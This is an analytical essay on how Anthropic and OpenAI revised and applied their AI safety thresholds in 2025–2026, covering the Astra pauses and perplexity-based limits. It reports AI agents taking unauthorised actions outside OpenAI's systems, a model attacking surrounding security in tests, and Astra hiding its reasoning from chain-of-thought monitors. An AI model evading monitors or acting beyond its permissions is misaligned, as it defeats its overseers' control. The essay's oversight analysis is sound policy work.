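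Anthropic kept to the threshold partly because it had prepared for it. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), work on the safeguards began while the latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still didn't need them. It also mattered that Anthropic's commitment didn't require proof of danger before it acted. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that nine months of further work, including a large randomised trial, had produced no compelling evidence that the risk was high, so if the commitment had required such proof, Anthropic might still have been waiting.

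He also credits the policy with making Anthropic's models harder to misuse, because so many departments had to cooperate. That is the best evidence that a preset threshold can change what a company does. It isn't evidence that Anthropic would have paused, since the safeguards were ready and releasing the model required relatively little sacrifice. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also describes an eleven-month gap in one of those safeguards, the classifiers (programs that screen for weapons-related requests). Anthropic later discovered and disclosed the gap.

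### Ruling out an automated researcher

The next threshold Anthropic's models approached was for AI that does AI research. Version 2.1 had split this threshold into AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5, the ability to dramatically accelerate progress. If a model reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have to make an affirmative case that it had identified and mitigated the risks of a model pursuing its own goals.

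On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, rather than relying on that judgement alone. This was much of what Anthropic would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold.

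Anthropic's evidence was thin and came partly from a survey of employees who used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the resulting argument and found the survey of little use because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are poor at answering such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on this evidence alone. It accepted that the risk was very low only because its own tests and experience in the months since the release also supported that conclusion.

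Two weeks after the February announcement, Anthropic replaced both thresholds with a single, higher one. It revised the new threshold twice in the next five months.

| In force from | What counts as crossing the AI research threshold |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 (v2.1) | AI R&D-4: fully automating an entry-level, remote researcher. AI R&D-5: dramatically accelerating AI progress |
| 24 February 2026 (v3.0) | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
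| 2 April 2026 (v3.1) | The same, with the doubling measured in what AI can do and not in researchers' productivity |
| 8 July 2026 (v3.4) | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the rate of progress, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely |

Anthropic dropped the lower threshold when it was struggling to rule out that its models had reached it. That threshold was the ability to do one junior employee's job, a far lower bar than doubling the pace of the whole field.

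### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, effective 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Until then the company had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed that wording and gave competition as the main reason. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

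The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks every leading developer should do. At the AI research threshold, Anthropic will pursue ambitious security research, log all its critical development work, use AI to search the logs for problems, and test its models' behaviour systematically. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which each developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including the best-equipped governments and the developer's own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to meeting that standard alone.

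Two kinds of document are meant to partly replace the old promise. A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable, not as hard commitments. In a *Risk Report* every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still have the final say. But if they justify a decision largely by the risk from rivals' models, the report also needs approval from the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board.

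Anthropic's promises to delay remain only in an appendix, and they depend on what competitors are doing. The appendix uses "highly capable" to mean a model that crosses the AI research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no rival soon will | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
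| Strong evidence shows that all rivals with such models have contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A rival is close behind and careless | Nothing specific, though Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" |

Anthropic rewrote the policy for the case in the last row. In 2025, it had to add safeguards when it couldn't tell whether a model was dangerous. But now it has no duty to delay if it can't tell how close its rivals are or how careful they have been. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

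Under the first row, Anthropic can use a lead to work on safety without losing that lead to a worse developer. But it could also have promised to delay by two or three months whenever a rival was close, and it did not.

### Crossing the threshold in November 2026

Later models were harder to assess. In June, the outside evaluator METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) depended more on Anthropic for its evidence, relying mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one employee.

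Anthropic changed the threshold again on 8 July. Readers of the earlier wording had asked whether it would be crossed if gains from better chips stopped but AI tools made up the difference, keeping the overall rate of progress steady. Progress would then be much faster than without AI, but Anthropic said this wouldn't count. The reason is fair, since the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, and a steady rate of progress isn't runaway. But the change narrowed the definition one week before 15 July, the cut-off date for the next Risk Report.

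That report, published in August, rated the risk from automated research as low. Anthropic said AI was speeding up its work, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a less confident sentence from the private version: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the danger was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private report's figures.

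An example in Anthropic's policy makes clear how little separates 1.97 from 2. If better methods and more computing power normally improve AI ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or 9² = 81 times. At 1.97 times the normal rate, the gain is

9^1.97 ≈ 76 times

Nobody can measure AI progress well enough to tell those apart. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as about 1.3 to 3. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold. With evidence like this, a company can honestly conclude either that its models have crossed the threshold or that they have not.

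Outsiders can't check the judgement either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. That may be true, and it is a respectable reason for a company worried about a race, but the redactions mean the public has to trust the two organisations that saw the figures.

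Anthropic then said that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces this through successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market flotation. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

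The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a safety document for its newest released model, that it didn't think the model had crossed the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed. Here the flexible wording made the threshold easier to cross. Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring the crossing when it could have waited months for firmer data.

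But the declaration didn't require a pause. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would report further. If Anthropic will soon have a model that crosses the threshold, it could have to delay under the first row of the appendix, but only if there is clear evidence that no rival is close. Otherwise the consequences are the security projects, the logging, the behavioural tests and an outside review of its reports.

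The version 3.0 threshold had been Anthropic's working definition of AI R&D-5. Karnofsky wrote that, under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed it would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally. Less than nine months after removing that requirement, Anthropic announced that it had met a reworded version of the threshold. The old policy's exception for careless rivals might have let Anthropic continue anyway, but it would have had to invoke the exception publicly.

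### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky had pushed for the rewrite for about a year and led it. He argues that the old commitments had become harmful because of ASL-4, the level after ASL-3. He thought ASL-4 would require protecting models against theft by the most capable governments, which Anthropic couldn't achieve within a year or two without stopping development, perhaps for years. He says staff had worked urgently towards ASL-3 because they could reach it, but found ASL-4 so daunting that they either tried long shots or did ordinary incremental work.

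His most important argument is about honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have badly damaged Anthropic, so he felt enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove that pressure. In a Risk Report, the company can describe a high risk without automatically stopping the business.

This is a serious point, and the November declaration is consistent with it. Anthropic may have found it easier to say that it had met the threshold because so little followed from saying so. But it could also have addressed the bias in its judgement by keeping the consequence and letting someone else decide whether the threshold had been met. It has gone some way towards this. Since 29 April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of any Risk Report, though it didn't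 do so for the August one.

Karnofsky also doubts that one company pausing alone would alarm anyone. He expects a long grey zone in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. He thinks a company that paused then would look deluded while its rivals raised more money and hired more staff. He doesn't rule out a unilateral pause and says he has privately written down circumstances that might call for one, but he doesn't believe anyone can specify them reliably in advance.

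The roadmap is an early test of his preference for achievable goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company aimed to build an internal method for breaking its own weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of paid outsiders. It finished in October 2026, almost three months early. This is real progress, although Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

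### The charge of a broken promise

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to admit it wouldn't keep the commitment, but still broke a promise. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects evidence of how Anthropic's staff had described the policy. When a critic complained in 2023 that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, one of its researchers, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and told the critic to read them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind Anthropic even if it later wanted to back out.

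Anthropic could always revise the policy, as its defenders stress, but this is a weak defence because the company benefited from the impression that its commitments were firmer. That impression helped it recruit people worried about AI and answer critics who wanted regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, conceded that much of the original text and many employees' statements had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were, and that this "merits criticism". Karnofsky also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression.

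The two sides are closer than their argument suggests. Habryka also calls the old policy unworkable, and Mowshowitz says that almost nobody wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had said it would. They disagree about how people should respond when a company loosens a commitment. Karnofsky would like people to judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening. Mowshowitz replies that a company that faces no consequences for breaking one commitment can't expect anyone to believe the next. In Bénabou and Tirole's terms, Karnofsky is asking people not to treat a lapse as a precedent, but such a rule gets its force from people treating lapses as precedents.

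Williams and Freund at first viewed the change negatively but came to accept it. They think Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use its exception, or drop the promise openly. They prefer the last, partly because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. They had also never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still think it could have made more commitments on its own, such as minimum spending on safety goals or board approval for its most capable models. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

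Some press coverage suggested another motive. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure*, linked the rewrite to the company's dispute with the US military over the use of its models. The timing doesn't support this explanation well. Thomas says staff were discussing something like version 3 by January 2025 and had seen similar drafts for at least three months, although the board approved it only shortly before publication.

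### A threshold without an alarm

Chris Painter of METR told TIME, which broke the story in February 2026, that he liked the new emphasis on reporting. But he was "concerned" that giving up thresholds that could halt development might have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

In November, Anthropic met the most consequential threshold in its policy. Zinner found this announced in a share prospectus, but found no separate notice in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy and that the Future of Life Institute, a group critical of the AI race, had condemned the company. The alarm came from journalists and campaigners, and Anthropic did not have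 to stop anything while people worked out what meeting the threshold meant.

Anthropic's record shows rewriting more clearly than the other two ways to lose a threshold. The company narrowed the insider rule eight days before the rule first applied, dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold two weeks after admitting that it could hardly rule it out, and removed the pause commitment less than nine months before announcing that a model had crossed a threshold. Each edit has a plausible reason, and Anthropic published them all. NASA's engineers also had plausible reasons each time, so we can't tell from the reasons alone whether Anthropic was learning or drifting.

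Anthropic has also changed its baseline. It used to promise an acceptable level of risk whatever others did, but its promises to delay now depend on where its rivals stand. It has kept one protection against the boiling frog problem, because it must acknowledge in its Risk Reports when absolute risk is high, even if its own share is small. Anthropic shows much less sign of treating survival as proof of safety. In its August report, it raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

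In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicts that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, Anthropic will again change its thresholds or find some other way to ignore the crossing. He also expects Anthropic to act on an obviously dangerous model that hasn't technically crossed a threshold. If he is right on both counts, the written thresholds no longer have much effect on Anthropic's decisions, and the public is relying on the judgement of its leaders.

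### What could count as new information

Whether the rewrite was a correction or a failure of resolve depends on what Anthropic learned between 2023 and 2026. Competition is the weakest candidate for a new lesson, because Anthropic foresaw it in 2023 and wrote a deliberately narrow exception for reckless rivals. The absence of strict regulation is nearly as weak, since Karnofsky himself says that it was no longer news by 2026 and didn't prompt the change. He had also suspected from the start that security against the most capable governments would be unachievable if powerful AI arrived soon.

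The grey zone is a better candidate. In 2023 the designers of these policies expected tests to show fairly clearly when a model had become dangerous, so that a company could warn others. The weapons trial, the staff survey and the figure of 1.97 all suggest that tests can leave this uncertain for a year or more. That is a real discovery, and it justifies changing what triggers a pause, but it doesn't obviously justify removing the pause. If danger will be hard to prove, a company has more reason to pause on suspicion, much as Anthropic in effect applied safeguards on suspicion in May 2025.

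The strongest justification for dropping the pause commitment would be an estimate showing that a pause by Anthropic would make the world more dangerous. Anthropic dropped the commitment without publishing one. Its policy requires an analysis of competitors only when Anthropic both judges the industry's risk to be high and relies on comparisons with rivals to defend going ahead.

Anthropic has since begun to argue for an industry-wide slowdown. Amodei called for one in September 2026, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish policy proposals on the speed of AI development by January 15, 2027. This is consistent with its view that one company pausing by itself doesn't work. It also means that Anthropic now thinks the pace of development may itself be dangerous, while its own policy lets it keep up that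 pace as long as a careless rival is close behind.

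## What OpenAI did when a model reached its Critical threshold

Anthropic removed its duty to pause before declaring it had met its AI research threshold. OpenAI still had a duty to halt on 7 August 2026, when it announced that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached Critical, the highest level in its safety policy. It stopped part of its training, then released the model 27 days after the announcement. The partial stop makes Astra the closest thing yet to a full trial of a preset pause threshold at a leading AI company.

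### What OpenAI had promised

*Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of OpenAI's framework, committed the company to rating its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of danger, including cybersecurity. OpenAI would rate each model with and without safeguards, and could keep developing it only if the rating with safeguards was high or lower. The critical threshold therefore limited training as well as release. A model that can break into well-defended computers is dangerous inside the company even before release.

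The 2023 document included an example that closely resembled what happened later. In it, OpenAI's staff forecast that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months, once its training is finished. The company stops training the model, adds safeguards until the risk is back down to high, and has an outside auditor confirm this before continuing. The audit depended on finding a qualified auditor, and OpenAI described pausing as a last resort.

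OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the first version in April 2025.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as Critical in cybersecurity | Without human help, the model finds unknown flaws in all software projects and builds working attacks on them. Or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal | The same, except that the first test covers "many hardened real-world critical systems" and not all software |
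| Duty at that level | Develop the model further only if safeguards bring its risk down to high | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Safeguards must also "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development |
| If a rival releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may lower its own requirements, on conditions |
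| Who decides | Company leadership, which the board can overrule | Company leadership, with oversight by a board committee |

The new definition made a halt more likely. The old version of the first test required a model to find flaws in all software, which hardly any model could do. Mowshowitz had complained in 2023, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, that the Critical thresholds seemed too high. Astra might not have met the old version, since the evidence OpenAI later described came from a few well-defended programs, but it could still have met the unchanged second test. This revision differs from most of the changes Zhu found, which weakened a commitment.

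The duty became looser, because the halt was to last only until OpenAI had *specified* good enough safeguards, which a company can do in a day. The separate requirement to minimise the risk set no numerical limit. In April 2025 OpenAI had not written a Critical standard, and said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that level.

The clause about rivals applies only if OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Suppose the rival's safeguards stop half of all attempted misuse and OpenAI's stop 95%. OpenAI could drop to just above half if it believed that attackers would use the rival's model instead. The most careless developer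 would then set the minimum level of protection for every developer with a similar clause. The clause also covers models that act on their own, where a rival's carelessness doesn't justify weaker safeguards. OpenAI didn't invoke the clause in its posts about Astra or publicly defend the release by pointing to rivals.

### Twenty-seven days in August and September

OpenAI announced two general training pauses in 2026, each after AI agents it was testing took unauthorised actions outside its systems. In the first incident, in July, the agents acted against another AI company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved in that incident, but OpenAI was still dealing with the consequences when Astra's test results came in.

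On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities in its Astra model. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, continued work that did, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official who said OpenAI had told the government voluntarily. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI would eventually release the model. The company was deciding when to do so, and gave no sign that it might not.

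On 18 August OpenAI described a wider slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in *reinforcement learning* on the newest models meant for release. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results after it has learned to predict text. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many Astra projects that hadn't moved to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* said this was not a pause on all research, training or products.

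OpenAI said the security work had greatly delayed its research, and estimated that its new monitoring required roughly 20% of the computing power used by whatever it monitored. It also said that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite, prompted by models approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

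OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level, and judged that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. It had released its first model treated as High in cybersecurity only about six months earlier.

In OpenAI's figures for the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other tests were designed to tempt each model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did.

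OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. Ordinary users got it with extra checks that can slow or stop a task. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to use a programme called Daybreak Blue to extend them to people who defend computer systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

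One of the safeguards had become less reliable. OpenAI's monitors work partly by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, disclosed that Astra could control this reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stressed that Astra mostly did this when instructed to, and that it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in other tests. However, good behaviour in tests is somewhat weaker evidence of safety when a model can hide its reasoning.

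OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026. It therefore released its first Critical model under a document it had already said was too narrow, without the update it had expected to make first. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, carries more legal weight because the company states in it that it is the safety framework California's law requires.

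### The second pause

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed another incident, from five days earlier, and again stopped training its most advanced models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) quoted Micah Carroll of OpenAI as saying that the company had also stopped running its most capable models internally. OpenAI said it would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap in its controls and doing more *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

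OpenAI resumed work later that autumn. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, it had tightened its security and barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models. A security team can check the ban on internet access, unlike the condition OpenAI stated in September, "only when we are confident".

### Threshold or incident

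Most news reports in August mentioned the Critical finding and the July incident together, and OpenAI cited both, but the dates help separate the two.

| Stop | What OpenAI stopped | What came just before | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July, about two weeks | Some training of advanced models, including some of Astra's | The July incident | Stronger isolation of training systems and wider monitoring |
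| From 7 August | Astra work that didn't meet the new controls | The finding that Astra might be Critical | Moving each project to a more secure system |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Both | New safety and security requirements |
| From 25 September | Training and internal use of the most capable models | The September incident | Tighter security and no internet access in training |

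The two-week pause that made headlines began before the Critical finding. Kahn dates it to late July, and OpenAI's post of 1 September ties it to the July incident. The September pause wasn't prompted by reaching a new level, since OpenAI had already designated Astra as Critical and released it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an even earlier stop that fits the same pattern, in which the company withdrew internal access to a model after it failed in ways that the tests before its use hadn't caught.

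So incidents caused the broadest stops. The threshold led to the partial halt of 7 August, the stricter treatment of all Astra work, and part of the delay to the largest run. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the threshold delayed Astra's release, because the company hadn't announced a release date.

This resembles NASA's record, in which managers grounded the shuttle for faults when everyone could see how those faults would lead to disaster. Nobody needs to argue about whether an incident is possible, because it has already happened, while a capability finding warns of something that hasn't happened yet. Thresholds are supposed to make companies stop on the warning alone, and OpenAI did that in August, though much less completely than after the incidents.

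#### A line that worked

The threshold arguably worked. OpenAI acted within a day of its finding and treated its failure to rule out danger as enough reason to slow down. When it applied its definition of Critical in September 2026, it had not changed the wording since April 2025. Anthropic, by contrast, reworded its AI research threshold several times in the months before declaring the threshold met.

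OpenAI also slowed down without an agreement. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the whole field would have to coordinate but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause. OpenAI therefore accepted delay and expense under commercial pressure while a close rival carried on, which is more than one would expect from the first of the three positions.

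On this view, the short halt is not a problem, because if the safeguards take three weeks, an if-then commitment requires only a three-week pause.

#### A brief halt and a line still to be redrawn

On the other reading, the way the halt ended shows that a company can cross a threshold without ever having to stop at it, if it announces at the same time that the model has reached the threshold and that the safeguards are adequate. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached Critical. But on 7 August OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might be Critical, and when it made the designation on 1 September, it had already decided that the safeguards were good enough. It therefore never publicly had a model that it both classed as Critical and considered inadequately protected.

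The larger weakness is that OpenAI defined the Critical threshold years ahead but did not define what safeguards would be enough to proceed once a model reached it. The framework set no minimum for the share of forbidden requests the model had to refuse. The model refused 91.5%, but the minimum could have been 80% or 99.9%. OpenAI had other layers of protection behind those refusals, so 91.5% may well have been enough. But OpenAI chose the tests itself and decided that the results were sufficient after seeing them, with a finished model waiting, which is the situation preset thresholds were meant to avoid. The 2023 example had at least included an outside audit at this point. In August OpenAI promised tests by government agencies and safety organisations, but the framework gave none of them a veto.

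On 28 August, OpenAI judged its controls strong enough to restart its largest run, and 23 days later it had another incident. This suggests that its standard for resuming was too low, though one failure doesn't prove that the decision was unreasonable on the evidence it had. OpenAI raised the standard the second time.

OpenAI has promised to redraw the line, but it is too early to say that it has. If the new framework gives Critical models stricter and more exact requirements, OpenAI will look like it learned from the episode. If the framework moves Critical to some level above Astra, the threshold will have produced one short slowdown before OpenAI replaced it. It would be unfair to call the episode a failure now, because OpenAI did slow down. But the threshold by itself accounts for only a few weeks of partial delay, and during those weeks OpenAI also had the July incident as a reminder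 of what could go wrong.

### Limits that are meant to rise

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki next proposed common limits for all developers, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a broader call for evolving limits on superintelligence, with proof of safeguards before each step up. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the limits could loosen as people gain confidence in safety techniques and as human abilities grow.

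The proposal gives no figure for the first limit, no test for whether the safeguards are ready, and no penalty for going ahead anyway, so developers who signed up today wouldn't know what they had agreed to. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that the essay also names no outside verifier or government overseer.

#### Perplexity as the measure

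Pachocki's suggested yardstick is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to guess the next fragment of a word. For each guess it gives a probability to every possible fragment. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the fragments that did come next, then over *n* fragments its *loss* is

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*

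and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave the right fragments probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. It was as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Lower figures are better.

OpenAI measures loss on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and says models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, developers would agree not to go below some level of loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

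A limit on loss is attractive because a developer knows the loss before the later training that makes a model good at research or hacking, so it could stop early. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes someone at METR who prefers it to a limit on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently. A limit on loss would account for those gains. Loss is also a single number, unlike Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research.

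#### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the attempt to find shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss does not measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's examples, which compare OpenAI's older models against an index of overall capability that Anthropic uses.

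| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model of the two.

Developers can also shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. A cap on pretraining would also push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous path. This is the most serious objection, because the limit could increase the risk it was meant to control.

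Loss figures from different companies aren't comparable, because each company measures loss on its own private code. A shared limit of 0.75 would therefore mean something different at OpenAI than at Anthropic. An independent body could test every company's models on the same secret sample of text, but someone would have to set up that body and developers would have to give it access to their models.

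Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also raised the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the companies. Combining measures would track danger better than loss does, but it would also give developers more room to argue about whether they had reached a limit, as Anthropic's experience with its own research threshold suggests.

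Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that carried over to the leading companies, which Ivanov doubts one can assume, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, so two years' worth of improvement would take a little under four. The capability allowed under a perplexity limit would therefore rise even if nobody changed the number, through many small improvements that each stay within the limit.

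### Whether rising limits discipline the one-more-step argument

A limit that everyone expects to rise is weaker than a fixed bright line, because nobody can argue that it is the last place to stop when a slightly higher limit is already planned. But a line that can never move will probably end up in the wrong place, and Koh and Sanguanmoo showed that a regulator can do well by resetting a hard cap as evidence comes in. So the reasons for raising the limit matter more than the fact that it rises.

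Altman and Brockman's second reason, the growth of human abilities, is a poor one. People can do more with AI than without it, so each better model would raise the limit for the next. Suppose the rule allows AI to be twice as capable as the best human experts, and today's AI makes those experts 50% more capable. The limit then rises by 50%, even though nobody has learned anything about safety. A baseline that moves with rivals' models lets companies drift upwards together in the same way. OpenAI's 2025 framework avoids this problem by using fixed years. It measures a model's help to OpenAI's researchers against what they could do in 2024, and its help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. The new limits could use a fixed year too.

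Growing confidence in safety techniques is a better reason if it comes from testing them. But confidence can also come from having passed several limits without harm, which is the one-more-step argument in a more official form. Developers could guard against this by writing down the test for each limit before any model reaches it, and by not accepting a clean record as a way to pass.

Even with honest tests, the risk would build up each time developers raised the limit. If each increase carries a 2% chance that they approve a model they can't control, there is an 18% chance that they make this mistake at least once in ten increases. A rule for raising limits therefore needs to account for how many times developers may use it.

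The essay also contains an argument for a final limit. Faisal quotes its warning that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If that is right, then past some level of capability no evidence of alignment could justify going further, because misalignment would no longer be the problem. Pachocki has said that developers must "establish a stopping point", but limits that rise whenever safeguards improve don't include one, and OpenAI hasn't said where it would be.

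Pachocki's version could make the next step harder to justify because it ties each limit to how well people can understand and monitor AI, which can get worse from one model to the next. By OpenAI's own account, it did get worse between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. If a rule had required OpenAI in September to improve monitoring before capability, OpenAI would have had to fix the monitoring first or explain publicly why it was releasing a more capable model that it could monitor less well.
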